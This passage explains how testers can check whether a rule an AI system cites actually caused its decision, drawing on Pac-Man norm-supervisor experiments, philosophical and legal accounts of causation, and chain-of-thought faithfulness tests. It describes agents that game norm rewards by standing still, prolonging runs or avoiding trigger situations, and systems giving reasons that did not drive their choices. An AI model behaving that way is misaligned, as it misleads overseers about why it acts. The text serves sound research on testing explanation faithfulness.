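In some designs, the learned component's own choice is easy to log. If an agent scores every available move before a shield removes any, its choice is the move with the highest score. But in GRACE, the decision-making module reads the permitted list before it proposes anything, so its proposal already reflects the rules. To log its own choice, the tester has to run the module again without the list.

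GRACE's rules also affect the action in two ways, through the list and through the guard, so disabling them could mean removing either or both. If the tester removes only the guard, the rules still reach the module as advice. If the tester withholds only the list, the module proposes actions without that advice, and the guard blocks those the rules forbid. Running both partial versions shows whether a rule worked by informing the module's choice or by blocking an action it proposed.

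In the invented hospital's original assistant, either the rule layer or the network can produce a refusal. Suppose the tester replays 1,000 recorded calls in shadow mode, and the layer logs a refusal for 200 of them. Of those 200 callers, the network refuses 150 by itself and would give the other 50 the diagnosis. In service, the assistant would refuse all 200 and cite the consent rule every time. The rule was necessary for 50 of those refusals, or 25%. The next section discusses what to conclude about the other 150.

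The tester should run this test on recorded calls, because a live line in shadow mode would give 50 diagnoses to people who had no right to them. For decisions already made in service, the tester can leave the layer on and read the network's score from the log. The logged score is just as informative here, because the network in this example computes it without any input from the layer.

In a longer task such as a game, once the rule layer changes one move, all later positions may differ, so comparing the fortieth move with the layer on to the fortieth move with it off makes no sense. Comparing totals over many games measures the layer's overall effect. To test one cited reason, the tester compares the move the agent made with the move it would have made from the same position without the layer.

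### Pac-Man with and without a supervisor

Researchers have published results for agents that play Pac-Man with the rule layer on and off. The player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, but after eating a power pellet can eat the ghosts for extra points. The researchers add a norm against eating ghosts, so an agent that follows it gives up those points.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a supervisor, a rule layer that removes forbidden moves from the agent's options. If every move violates a norm, the supervisor recommends those that violate the norms least. Some agents trained only on the game score, while others were also penalized whenever the supervisor detected a violation. This penalty training resembles shadow mode because the supervisor checked moves without blocking them, but its results changed how the agent learned.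 Neufeld then tested each agent for 1,000 games with the supervisor on and 1,000 with it off.

| Maze | Training | Ghosts eaten, supervisor off | Ghosts eaten, supervisor on | Games won, off | Games won, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one ghost | Score only | 851 | 0 | 68.5% | 46.6% |
| Small, one ghost | Score and penalties | 142 | 1 | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Large, two ghosts | Score only | 1,669 | 43 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
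| Large, two ghosts | Score and penalties | 34 | 21 | 91.9% | 90.4% |

The supervisor made a very large difference to the agents trained on the score alone. The 43 ghosts eaten in the large maze with the supervisor on probably come from positions where two scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man and he had to eat one. For the agent trained with penalties in the same maze, the count fell only from 34 to 21 when the supervisor was switched on, which could be chance. That agent had already learned to leave ghosts alone, so it didn't need the supervisor for most of its compliant moves.

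These totals don't show why an agent made a particular move. Even the agent trained only on the score must sometimes have turned away from a scared ghost to collect a pellet. If the supervisor had logged "do not eat the ghost" at that moment, the norm would have been in force but would not have caused the move.

One of Neufeld's variations gives unusually clear evidence because the norm depended on the ghosts' colours, which the learned agent couldn't perceive. In the large maze, the agent's inputs counted nearby ghosts but did not distinguish the blue one from the orange one. Neufeld added a norm that permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. With the supervisor on, the agent trained on the score alone ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. With the supervisor off, it had eaten 823 blue and 846 orange. The agent couldn't tell the colours apart, so the difference must have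 come from the supervisor. With the same inputs, the agent trained with penalties did not learn to use the permission. It ate 18 blue ghosts and 17 orange ones until Neufeld gave it a separate input for each colour.

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming, where a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. Each norm is a constraint that a solution can violate for a penalty, which is larger for more important norms. Given a norm against eating either ghost, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games with the new supervisor and 43 with the earlier one, a difference that could be due to chance.

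Hatschka and colleagues ran no games with their supervisor off, so the 31 doesn't measure how many violations it prevented. They did change the rules, and the behaviour changed as each rule set required. When the norms protected both ghosts, Pac-Man ate 18 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. When they protected only the blue ghost, he ate 788. Under a third set, which let him eat the orange ghost only after he had already eaten a ghost, he ate 43. He ate at most 13 blue ghosts under each set. Replacing the rules in a layer is like rewriting a rule in a prompt, and it needs no retraining if the agent did not learn the old rules.

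The winning agents in these games had exact norms and a score to play for, which moral judgments in ordinary language lack. The nearest comparison involves Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Jahn and colleagues report that combining Delphi with symbolic moral reasoning, which represents constraints as a graph, made its judgments more consistent and more robust on adversarial scenarios. That is evidence that the constraints changed some of its verdicts. To test whether a cited constraint changed a particular verdict, a tester still needs to know what Delphi alone would have answered in that case.

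### What an execution trace contains

The norm in Neufeld's games requires Pac-Man to be benevolent, rather than directly forbidding him to eat ghosts, and a series of definitions connects benevolence to the game. Eating a person is not benevolent, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a scared ghost's square counts as eating it. A useful trace of a blocked move would therefore list the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost, the ghost's scared state, each definition, and the duty of benevolence.

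Once the whole chain is recorded, a tester can remove one link at a time. If the tester deletes the definition that makes the blue ghost a person, the supervisor should permit the move, even though the duty of benevolence remains. If the supervisor still blocks the move, some other rule must be responsible.

A trace should also list the rules that applied but were defeated. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic whose proofs mark each rule as applicable, discarded because its conditions don't hold, or defeated by an exception or a higher-ranking rule. For the patient who says he will hurt himself and asks the assistant not to intervene, such a trace would list the privacy rule as defeated by the duty to report. It would list that duty and the rule about following patients' wishes as undefeated, so the tester could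 see that the rules left the choice to the learned module.

The supervisor also logs the norms that the agent violates and the conditions at the time. Neufeld and colleagues used these records to confirm that the violations had been unavoidable and to write further norms that would prevent them.

Counts from a log are weaker evidence than the log itself. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a working version of the bridge robot and ranked rescue above not pushing people. In 1,000 runs, the robot delivered every package and rescued someone in each of the 631 runs where a person fell into the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times and detected a conflict between its duties 44 times. Dargasz concludes that it pushed people only when the duty to rescue overrode the duty not to push. The matching totals fit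 that conclusion, but they would also match if some pushes had happened without a conflict and the same number of conflicts without a push. A log of the rules in force at each push would show whether that happened.

### Alternative and joint derivations

A trace can be long even for a simple decision, and its order may hide that several rules led to the same conclusion. Researchers in answer set programming use a compact notation, called a causal justification, to show how a conclusion was reached. They label each fact and rule, multiply the labels of those needed together, and add the terms for alternative ways of reaching the conclusion.

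Suppose the hospital's layer has two rules. Rule r₁ is "do not disclose without consent" and rule r₂ is "no diagnoses by phone". A caller asks for a diagnosis (d), consent is missing (m), and the request comes by telephone (t). The justification of the refusal is:

refuse = (d × m × r₁) + (d × t × r₂)

Each bracket is a complete derivation, so either is enough for the layer to refuse. To test the effect of removing a fact or rule, the tester replaces its label with 0. Deleting the consent rule removes only the first bracket, so the layer still refuses. Putting consent on record sets m to 0 and has the same result. If the caller asks about visiting hours instead, d becomes 0, both brackets disappear, and the layer no longer refuses. A label is necessary for the layer's refusal if it appears in every bracket, and here only d does.

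Many programs stop at the first rule that settles a question. A rule layer that did this would log only the consent rule, and a tester reading the trace would not learn about the telephone rule. The layer therefore has to find every derivation, at least during the test.

Setting labels to 0 gives the right answer here because neither rule has an exception. Suppose there were a third rule, "refuse if the caller has not given a reference number, unless consent is missing, in which case ask a nurse". With consent missing, this rule does not fire, so it has no bracket in the justification. Putting consent on record would make it fire and produce a refusal that the formula does not predict. When rules have exceptions, the tester should change the fact and run the layer again. The full notation also records the order in which rules apply, which the example leaves out.

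Even a complete justification covers only the layer. The assistant also refuses when the network's score is at least 0.5, and including that path adds a third term, n:

refuse = (d × m × r₁) + (d × t × r₂) + n

If the tester deletes both rules, the outcome is still n for caller A, whose score is 0.8, but not for caller B, whose score is 0.3. The layer's traces for the two callers are identical and show only that the rules fired. To see that the rules changed the outcome for B and not for A, the tester needs the learned component's own choice, which is logged beside the trace.

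### What the runs and the trace can miss

An agent that trained with the rule layer on may have adapted to it. Dargasz tested this with a robot that could cross a river by either of two bridges, one of them blocked by a person who never moved. A robot trained without the layer learned the shortest route, which led across the blocked bridge. When Dargasz switched the layer on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and never reached its destination in 1,000 runs. A robot trained with the layer on used the other bridge and arrived every time.

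With the shield switched off, the second robot would probably still use the free bridge, because it had learned that route. The tester would find no difference and might conclude that the rule against pushing people had not affected the robot's choice, although the rule had shaped the route in training. The tester could make the opposite mistake with the first robot. It fails with the shield on because its old habit conflicts with the new rule, so its failure is weak evidence of how a robot would behave if it had learned the task under that rule.

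Neufeld's table avoids both mistakes by comparing two kinds of training, each with the supervisor on and off. In the large maze, switching the supervisor on saved 13 ghosts for the agent trained with penalties and 1,626 for the agent trained on the score alone. With the supervisor off, training with penalties instead of on the score alone saved 1,635. So if the agent trained with penalties gave "the supervisor stopped me" as its reason for leaving a ghost alone, that would usually be false. "Training on the norm taught me to" would be much closer to the truth.

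An agent can comply without rules. For comparison, Dargasz trained a robot with no rules, rewarding deliveries and rescues and penalizing pushing. In 1,000 runs it delivered every package, pushed nobody and made a rescue in every run where someone fell in. An observer who saw only the outcomes would have no reason to think that the robot with the rule layer was the one following rules.

Information can also bypass the rule layer. In GRACE, the decision-making module reads the patient's original message as well as the permitted list. If the message mentions self-harm, a language model used as that module may decide to call for help before the rules have any influence. Jahn and colleagues mention that the moral module could filter the message to hide morally relevant details from the decision-making module. As with the missing colours in Pac-Man, a decision that depended on a hidden detail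 would then have to come from the rules. But the filter would have to catch every clue, and a message with the mention of self-harm removed may still sound desperate.

A learned component can also sit inside the layer. In Dargasz's robot, explicit rules determine that it must not push anyone, but a neural network estimates which moves would do so, and the shield blocks a move when the estimate exceeds 0.8. The network learned to avoid moving into an occupied square, but the program that judged the robot was stricter and counted any move on the bridge as a violation while a person was there. Both versions of the rule would appear in a trace under the same name. Disabling the rule removes the robot's version, so a positive result doesn't show that the rule as a human reader would understand it had any effect.

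A rule may also influence an agent without firing. In Neufeld's large maze, one training method gave the norm absolute priority over the score, and the resulting agent stood still at its starting position for the whole game, where it could not violate the norm. Its record would show no violations and its trace no blocked moves, even though the norm was the reason it did nothing. A less obvious way to avoid triggering the norm would be to never eat a power pellet, since the ghosts are vulnerable only after the agent eats one.

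The way researchers reward compliance can encourage this. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes agents that receive a reward for each moment in which they comply. Because a norm that isn't in force counts as satisfied, such an agent may prolong its run to collect more rewards. The paper's own method penalises violations instead, which removes the incentive to linger, but an agent can still reduce its penalties by avoiding situations where the norm applies.

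Avoidance can be a better way to comply. For example, an agent can learn not to let two scared ghosts trap it, which a supervisor that reacts one move at a time can't teach it. To detect avoidance, the tester should count how often the triggering facts occur, as well as how often the agent violates the norm. Suppose the hospital's assistant finds that callers lack consent in 200 of 1,000 calls with the layer off, but in only 20 of the same callers' conversations after training with the layer on. If it now transfers most callers to the switchboard before looking at their records, the consent rule almost never fires. The trace would make the rule look unimportant, even though it probably caused the transfers.

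Finally, a rule may fire correctly on a wrong fact. The Pac-Man supervisors take the ghosts' positions from the game, so they are unlikely to get them wrong. Neufeld assumes a function that supplies the true facts for each state of the game. A hospital's rule layer has to get its facts from a record system or from a network that interprets speech, and either can make a mistake. If the layer looks up a patient with a similar name and finds no consent, its trace will show the consent rule firing on "consent missing". If the rule is disabled, the system gives the caller the diagnosis. Every test so far correctly supports the citation, because the rule did cause the refusal, even though the caller had valid consent.

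The tester can catch this by comparing the facts in the trace with the original records and then rerunning the layer with any errors corrected. Whether the error is in a fact or a rule also matters for repairs. When a human overseer objects to an action in GRACE, the moral module checks whether its list was wrong or whether the other modules departed from a correct list. If the list was wrong, it adds a rule or changes the ranking. But a misread fact can also make the list wrong, and a new rule would then leave the error in place and might change decisions in cases where the layer had read the facts correctly.

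## Cases where the rule and the learned judgment both support the decision

Disabling the hospital's consent rule would leave 150 of its 200 refusals unchanged, because the network would have refused those callers by itself. But in all 150 cases, the rule applied and returned a refusal. A removal test gives the same null result whether a rule is idle or works alongside something else that would have produced the same decision, so the null result alone doesn't show that the rule did nothing.

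### Overdetermination and preemption

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be, this is preemption. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken if Suzy had not thrown.

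Preemption has been a serious problem for theories that explain causation by what would have happened without the cause. David Lewis published the best-known of these theories in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that doubts about how it handled preemption led him to revise it heavily. In the revision, *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis says he used to think that all preemption worked by cutting, in which a complete chain of events runs from the real cause to the effect while something interrupts the backup's chain. The interruption can come early, as when Billy sees Suzy throw and keeps his rock, or late, when his rock is already in the air.

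Lewis came to accept a second kind of preemption, trumping, in which neither causal process is interrupted. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order their soldiers to advance, and the soldiers do. They hear both orders, but would have obeyed the major if the orders had conflicted. Lewis concludes that the major's order caused the advance.

These labels depend on a prior view about what counts as a cause, so *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines them in a way that works with any theory of causation. An overdetermining cause is one that the theory accepts even though it fails the but-for test. A putative cause would pass the but-for test if some of the accepted causes had been different and some other facts had stayed the same. A preempted cause is a putative cause that the theory rejects. Billy's throw is putative because the breaking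 would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown, and it is preempted if the theory does not count it as a cause. A tester who reports that the learned judgment preempted the cited rule is therefore relying on some theory of causation and should name it.

### The order in which the parts run

The hospital could build its assistant in several ways, and each version would give caller A, whose learned score is 0.8, the same refusal with the same citation.

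| Design | What happens on A's call | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The rule runs first, and the network runs only if no rule fires | The rule refuses, and the network never runs | The rule preempts the learned judgment |
| The rule runs last, as a guard that checks proposals to disclose | The network proposes a refusal, and the guard has nothing to block | The learned judgment preempts the rule |
| Both run in parallel, and either can refuse | Both refuse | Overdetermination |
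| Both run in parallel, and the assistant acts on the first refusal | The rule lookup finishes first | The rule preempts the learned judgment late |
| Both run in parallel, and the rule layer has the last word whenever it gives a verdict | Both refuse, and the assistant obeys the layer | The rule trumps the learned judgment |

An AI system's citation of a rule is true if the rule runs before the learned judgment, but false if it runs afterward, even though the rule covers the decision and would have blocked a disclosure. The therapy assistant applies rules at both points, so a tester would have to find out at which point the rule affected the decision.

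Overdetermination and trumping look the same on A's call because both parts return a verdict and the verdicts agree. A call where the verdicts disagree can distinguish the two cases. Caller C's score stays at 0.8 even with consent on record. If the layer then returns "disclose" and the assistant obeys, the layer has priority, which is trumping. If the assistant refuses, either part can cause a refusal on its own, which is overdetermination.

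### What counts as an actual cause

Computer scientists use "actual cause" for the cause of one particular event, such as A's refusal, as opposed to a general tendency. The most widely used definitions come from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern's modified version, from 2015, has three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome both occurred. Second, changing the candidate would have changed the outcome if some set of other facts, possibly empty, had been held as they actually were. Third, no smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

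The second condition handles preemption. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate it with an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But the bank never ran a credit check, so Alice never failed one. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose she were a man, the bank lends her the money, so her gender was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes her credit a cause. A rejection letter that cited her credit would therefore give a false reason, even though her credit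 was bad and the bank does reject men for bad credit.

In the hospital's original design, where either the rule or the learned judgment can trigger a refusal, the definition gives a different result for caller A. Changing only the rule or only the score still leaves A with a refusal, while changing both gets A the diagnosis. So the cause is the rule and the learned judgment together, and each is only part of it.

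The original definition by Halpern and Pearl lets a tester set other facts to values they did not have. If the tester lowers A's score to 0.2, the refusal depends on the rule, so the rule is a cause on its own. The learned judgment is also a cause, because the refusal depends on it when the rule is disabled. A test by the legal scholar Richard Wright gives the same result. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The enabled rule and the recognised lack of consent were together sufficient to refuse A, and the lack of consent would not have been sufficient without the rule. The score of 0.8 was sufficient by itself, so the learned judgment also counts as a cause.

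The choice of test changes how many of the hospital's 200 citations an auditor would report as true. Suppose all 150 callers whom the network would have refused are like A. If a citation is true only when the caller would have got an answer without the cited rule, 50 are true. Under the original definition or Wright's test, all 200 are true. Under the modified definition, 50 name a whole cause and 150 name one of the two parts of a cause.

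The definitions also differ on weak contributions. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition and Wright's test, only Julie is a cause of his death, while under the two earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl, Jane is one too. Dyrkolbotn favors the earlier definitions because the modified one makes Jane's status depend on what Julie could have done. If Julie's only other option was half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause.

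An AI system can have the same structure. Suppose an assistant refuses when its reasons add up to at least 1 point, and on one call the consent rule is worth 0.5 and the learned judgment is worth 1. If the learned judgment could have been worth 0, the assistant would have answered without it, so the modified definition counts the judgment as the whole cause and the rule as no cause. If the judgment could never have fallen below 0.5, preventing the refusal requires changing both, and the rule is half the cause. The rule also counts as part of a cause if the tester describes the learned judgment as two components worth 0.5 each, because removing any two of the three reasons then changes the answer. The call is the same under all these descriptions, so a finding that the rule "was not a cause" may reflect how the tester drew the causal diagram.

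### Rule on or off, score kept or neutralised

The evidence comes from the same four runs whichever definition of cause the tester uses. The tester runs the case with the rule on and with it off, each time once with the learned score kept and once with it neutralised, meaning replaced by a value that gives no reason to refuse.

| Rule on, score kept | Rule off, score kept | Rule on, score neutralised | Rule off, score neutralised | What produced the refusal |
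|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Either the rule or the learned judgment was enough (caller A) |
| Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer | The rule was necessary, and enough without the score (caller B) |
| Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer | The learned judgment was necessary, and enough without the rule |
| Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer | It took both |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Something else was enough, or the neutralising failed |

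The last run, with both the rule and the score removed, is easy to leave out, but the others are hard to interpret without it. If the assistant still refuses A in that run, some third influence was enough to cause the refusal. The rule may then have contributed nothing, even when the assistant refuses A with the rule on and the score neutralised.

When a system's decisions vary from run to run, the tester compares refusal rates. Suppose an assistant refuses in 98% of runs with the rule and the learned judgment both in place, 95% with the rule off, 97% with the learned judgment's score neutralised and 4% with both removed. The rule raises the rate by 3 points when the learned judgment is present and by 93 points when it isn't. The 90-point difference is the part of the rule's effect that the learned judgment hides when the tester removes only the rule.

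The neutral value needs as much thought as the rule. In the points example, a neutral value of 0 gives refuse, refuse, answer, answer, which looks like the learned judgment acting alone. A neutral value of 0.5 gives refuse, refuse, refuse, answer, which looks like overdetermination. A defensible choice is the typical score on ordinary calls that the assistant answers correctly, and the tester should choose the value before seeing any results. Setting the score to 0 may represent a network that is more likely to disclose than the real one ever is.

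Running the design on the 150 callers tests the assumption that they are all like A. Suppose 140 are, but the assistant refuses the other 10 in all four runs because a second rule protects patients who are minors. For those 10, the tester also has to switch the second rule on and off, which makes eight runs. Each additional rule to test doubles the number of runs, so it helps to work out from the written policy which rules could apply before starting.

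Language models that read the rule in their instructions have no separate score for learned judgment that testers can override. The closest substitute is to alter the case until the model reliably answers when the rule is deleted, then restore the rule. If the model now refuses, the rule can produce a refusal without support from the learned judgment. The test uses a similar case, though, and the model may treat the original differently.

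### How a trace separates the patterns

Every design in the table, including the two in which one part preempts the other early, gives Caller A the same results across the four runs: refuse, refuse, refuse, answer. The runs show what each part could have done, but the trace is needed to determine what each part did in the actual decision.

The interpretation of the fourth run, with the rule off and the score neutralised, depends on what the log shows. If the rule runs first, the log of A's call contains no score because the network never ran. Leaving the network out therefore matches what happened, and the only real change in the fourth run is the missing rule. By the modified definition, the rule alone was the cause. If the rule runs last, the log shows that it blocked nothing. Leaving the rule out then matches what happened, and the learned judgment alone was the cause. If the log shows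 that both parts returned a refusal and that either was enough to decide the case, the fourth run changes two things that contributed to the decision, and the case is overdetermined.

Dyrkolbotn turns this use of evidence into the principle that preemption requires proof. A possible cause should count as a cause unless some further fact, not itself one of the causes, shows that something blocked it. For Billy, that fact is that his rock did not hit the bottle. For the network, it would be a log entry showing that it never ran. Under this principle, a tester with no such entry should treat the rule and the learned judgment as joint contributors. Dyrkolbotn also objects that the standard analysis of the bottle relies on a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's accurate rock misses anyway, which the model rules out. The objection has less force for software, since a tester can switch off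 both parts and run the result.

Logs can mislead about whether the rule or the network acted first. A guard that evaluates its rules on every call will log the consent rule as firing on A's call, even if the network had already proposed a refusal. The tester should therefore check whether the log shows the guard rejecting a proposal. Test settings can also mislead. If the layer stops at the first rule that applies in normal operation but lists every rule that applies during a test, the test log will show several active reasons where only one acted. The tester should use a log from normal operation to decide what caused the refusal, and the fuller log to list the backups.

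### Dividing the credit

Some researchers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree. Hana Chockler and Halpern, whose measure Urbaniak and colleagues describe, set a cause's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a committee votes 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch before one member's vote mattered, so each member's degree is 1/6. For caller B, the rule's degree is 1 because nothing else has to change. For caller A, the learned score has to change before the decision depends on the rule, so the rule's degree is 1/2. The learned judgment's degree is also 1/2.

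These numbers are not shares of a whole. The rule and the missing consent both get 1 for B's refusal because the refusal depended on each of them. The numbers also don't measure strength, so the rule gets 1/2 for A whether the learned score is 0.8 or only just over the threshold. They do depend on what the log records. If the network never ran on A's call, the tester can hold that fact fixed without changing anything, and the rule's degree rises from 1/2 to 1.

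Urbaniak and colleagues propose a finer score, probabilistic causal impact, for systems that involve chance. Their method repeatedly draws a random group of candidate causes that includes the one under study, and a random group of other facts to hold as they were. For each draw, it runs a model of the system twice with the same random noise, once with the candidate causes at their actual values and once with them changed. For yes-or-no outcomes, a draw counts when the first run reproduces the actual outcome and the second reverses it, and the score is the average over many draws.

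They test the new score on a version of the bank that checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, accepts 5% of the men who fail the check and rejects 10% of the women who pass. The probability that a factor was both necessary and sufficient is 0.18 for Alice's bad credit and 0.045 for her gender. That order is wrong, because the bank probably never checked her credit. The new score is 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, but gender ranks higher only if the calculation sometimes holds the result of the credit check fixed. Credit still has a sizeable score partly because the bank might have checked hers. A log entry showing that it hadn't would remove that uncertainty, so it makes sense to read the trace before computing any score.

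The researchers also built a test with known answers, in which the outcome was a sum of several parts. One part counted only the larger of two inputs, which imitates overdetermination. Another was an input that counted only while a gate was open, which imitates preemption. They measured the scores relative to a control input that had no effect. When the two competing inputs were close in size, changing them did not clearly distinguish the larger from the smaller (a difference of 0.09, below the noise threshold of 0.15), but holding each at its actual value did (0.35). This supports measuring sufficiency as well as necessity when there may be a backup cause.

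The evidence on preemption is weaker. The gated input scored below the threshold with the gate closed (0.11) and above it with the gate open (0.25), as the researchers had predicted. But the difference of 0.14 had a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.37, so the test did not establish that opening the gate raised the score. The researchers report that all ten of their checks passed, but disclose that they considered twelve and that this comparison was one of the two that did not pass. Two scores can fall on either side of a threshold by chance, so the rise does not follow from the passing checks on the individual scores, although the researchers argue that it does.

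For the hospital's assistant, the tester can learn more directly from four runs what the score would summarise. The method is more useful when there are dozens of rules. On a benchmark made of many copies of the Suzy and Billy case, an exact search for causes reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables, while the sampling method still identified the right cause more than 85% of the time at about 60 variables. However, the sampling method needs an accurate model of the system and gives no warning when the model is wrong.

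### Backups inside a neural network

So far the learned judgment has been one number that a tester can keep or override. But inside a neural network, many components work at once, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that the usual practice of removing them one at a time systematically misses some that matter. Suppose two neurons both raise the activity of a third, and either one alone brings it close to its ceiling. Removing just one barely changes the third, so neither seems important.

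In some networks, other components take over when one is removed. Mueller cites backup heads, parts of a language model that take over a job when the part that normally does it is removed, and the Hydra effect, in which one layer makes up for the loss of another. Mueller classifies both as preemption and says that removing components one at a time would reveal the main component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is weaker than the component it replaces. If the backup fully restores the output, removing the main component doesn't change the output, as with caller A's rule, and the tester misses both components.

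Testing every combination isn't feasible, since 1,000 components already form 499,500 pairs. Mueller recommends removing active components and activating inactive ones, then keeping any component for which either change affects the behaviour. In cases of preemption, a tester can remove the components already found and check which others now matter. This is harder when the causes act at the same time, because the tester has no first component to start from. Activating a component shows only that it can produce the behaviour, as Billy's throw could, not that it did.

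When Mueller wrote, it was unclear how widespread the problem was. Researchers had documented backups in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Causes inside a network also often add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. This is a reason to record probabilities as well as verdicts. Mueller also warns that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, tests would miss some kinds of causes more often than others. Common moral norms seem likely to be stored redundantly, since they appear in many forms in training data, but this is a guess.

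### The courts' same-decision test

American courts face this question when an employer has both a lawful and an unlawful reason for the same act. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher, and cited two incidents. Doyle had made obscene gestures at students in the cafeteria, and he had told a radio station about a school memo on how teachers should dress. Only the second was free speech protected by the Constitution.

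The lower courts ruled for Doyle because the radio call had played a substantial part in the board's decision. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Doyle first had to show that the protected call was a substantial or motivating factor, but the board could then still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a teacher whom the board would have let go anyway could end up better off for having made the call.

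The two steps correspond closely to the hospital's runs. Suppose a judge finds the consent rule unlawful and both callers sue. Each can show that the rule contributed, because it was triggered and was enough by itself to produce the refusal. The hospital then replays the calls with the rule off. It can show that A would still have been refused, but it can't show this for B, so B wins and A loses. The hospital can produce this evidence in minutes. A school board can't rerun its meeting, so a court has to infer the answer from testimony and past practice.

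The test decides who wins but not what caused the decision, because the employer can win even if the radio call was a real motive. Congress later set a different rule for job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer breaks the law if race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors were too, and proof that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the employee can recover. In effect, the statute uses a definition of cause like Wright's to decide whether the employer did wrong, and the but-for test to decide the remedy.

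It also leaves open how to treat a backup that never operated. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Court refused to let an employer rely in this way on misconduct it had discovered only after firing the employee, since the misconduct could not have motivated the firing. A network that never ran on A's call because the rule ran first likewise played no part at the time. The network differs in that the hospital had installed it to make such decisions.

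The test also doesn't specify how far back to remove the unlawful reason. A's learned score was high only because consent was missing, and the network may have learned to give weight to consent from calls on which staff enforced the rule the judge struck down. The assistant still refuses A when the rule is switched off today, but it might not if the rule had also been absent from the training calls.

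## Editing the principle in the model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the sister calls, the hospital's model might write that she is on the contact list, but that the patient has asked for privacy and the privacy rule makes no exception for family, so it should refuse. It then refuses and cites the rule.

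A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. The sentence about privacy could therefore help cause the refusal. A tester can check this by editing the reasoning while leaving the call and the written rules unchanged.

### Four edits

| Edit | What the tester does | What a changed decision shows |
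|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning just before the privacy sentence and makes the model answer at once | The refusal depended on that sentence or on something after it |
| Deletion | Removes the privacy sentence and keeps the rest | The refusal depended on that sentence, and the remaining text did not make up for it |
| Replacement | Writes in another principle, such as "relatives on the contact list are entitled to an answer", and lets the model continue | The decision responds to what the reasoning says at that point |
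| Resampling | Cuts just before the sentence and has the model write the rest again, perhaps 100 times | The sentence made refusal more or less likely than the model's other ways of continuing |

Plain deletion is the weakest of these, because the later sentence "I should refuse" stays and the model will probably follow it. Truncation removes the later text too. *LIFT* (2025) defines the truncation score of a step as the answer's log-probability given all the reasoning, minus its log-probability given only the steps before that one. Suppose the model refuses the sister with probability 0.92 after its full reasoning and 0.46 when the tester cuts the reasoning before the privacy sentence. The score is then log(0.92/0.46), or about 0.69.

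That score covers the privacy sentence and everything after it. To isolate the sentence, the tester also ends the reasoning immediately after it and measures the probability of refusing at that point. If the probability is already 0.90, the sentence accounts for most of the rise. If it is 0.48, most of the rise comes from something later.

### Early tests on exam questions

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked a 175-billion-parameter model to think step by step, collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, and cut each sample off after every sentence to see what the model would answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

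In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there. The test ranked the question sets in nearly the same order as the first. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, and paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same. So the benefit of the reasoning probably came from its content, not from extra computing time or a hidden code in the wording.

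On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. That is a concern for moral rules, since refusing an obviously harmful request is usually an easy decision. But moral questions made up only a small part of the eight sets, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason before answering.

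### Reasons written before and after the answer

These tests work only if the model wrote the principle before it decided. If the model tells the sister "I can't share that, because the patient has asked for privacy", it refuses before it gives the reason, so deleting the reason can't change the refusal. A reason given afterwards may still be true, but a tester would have to check it by editing the case or the rule.

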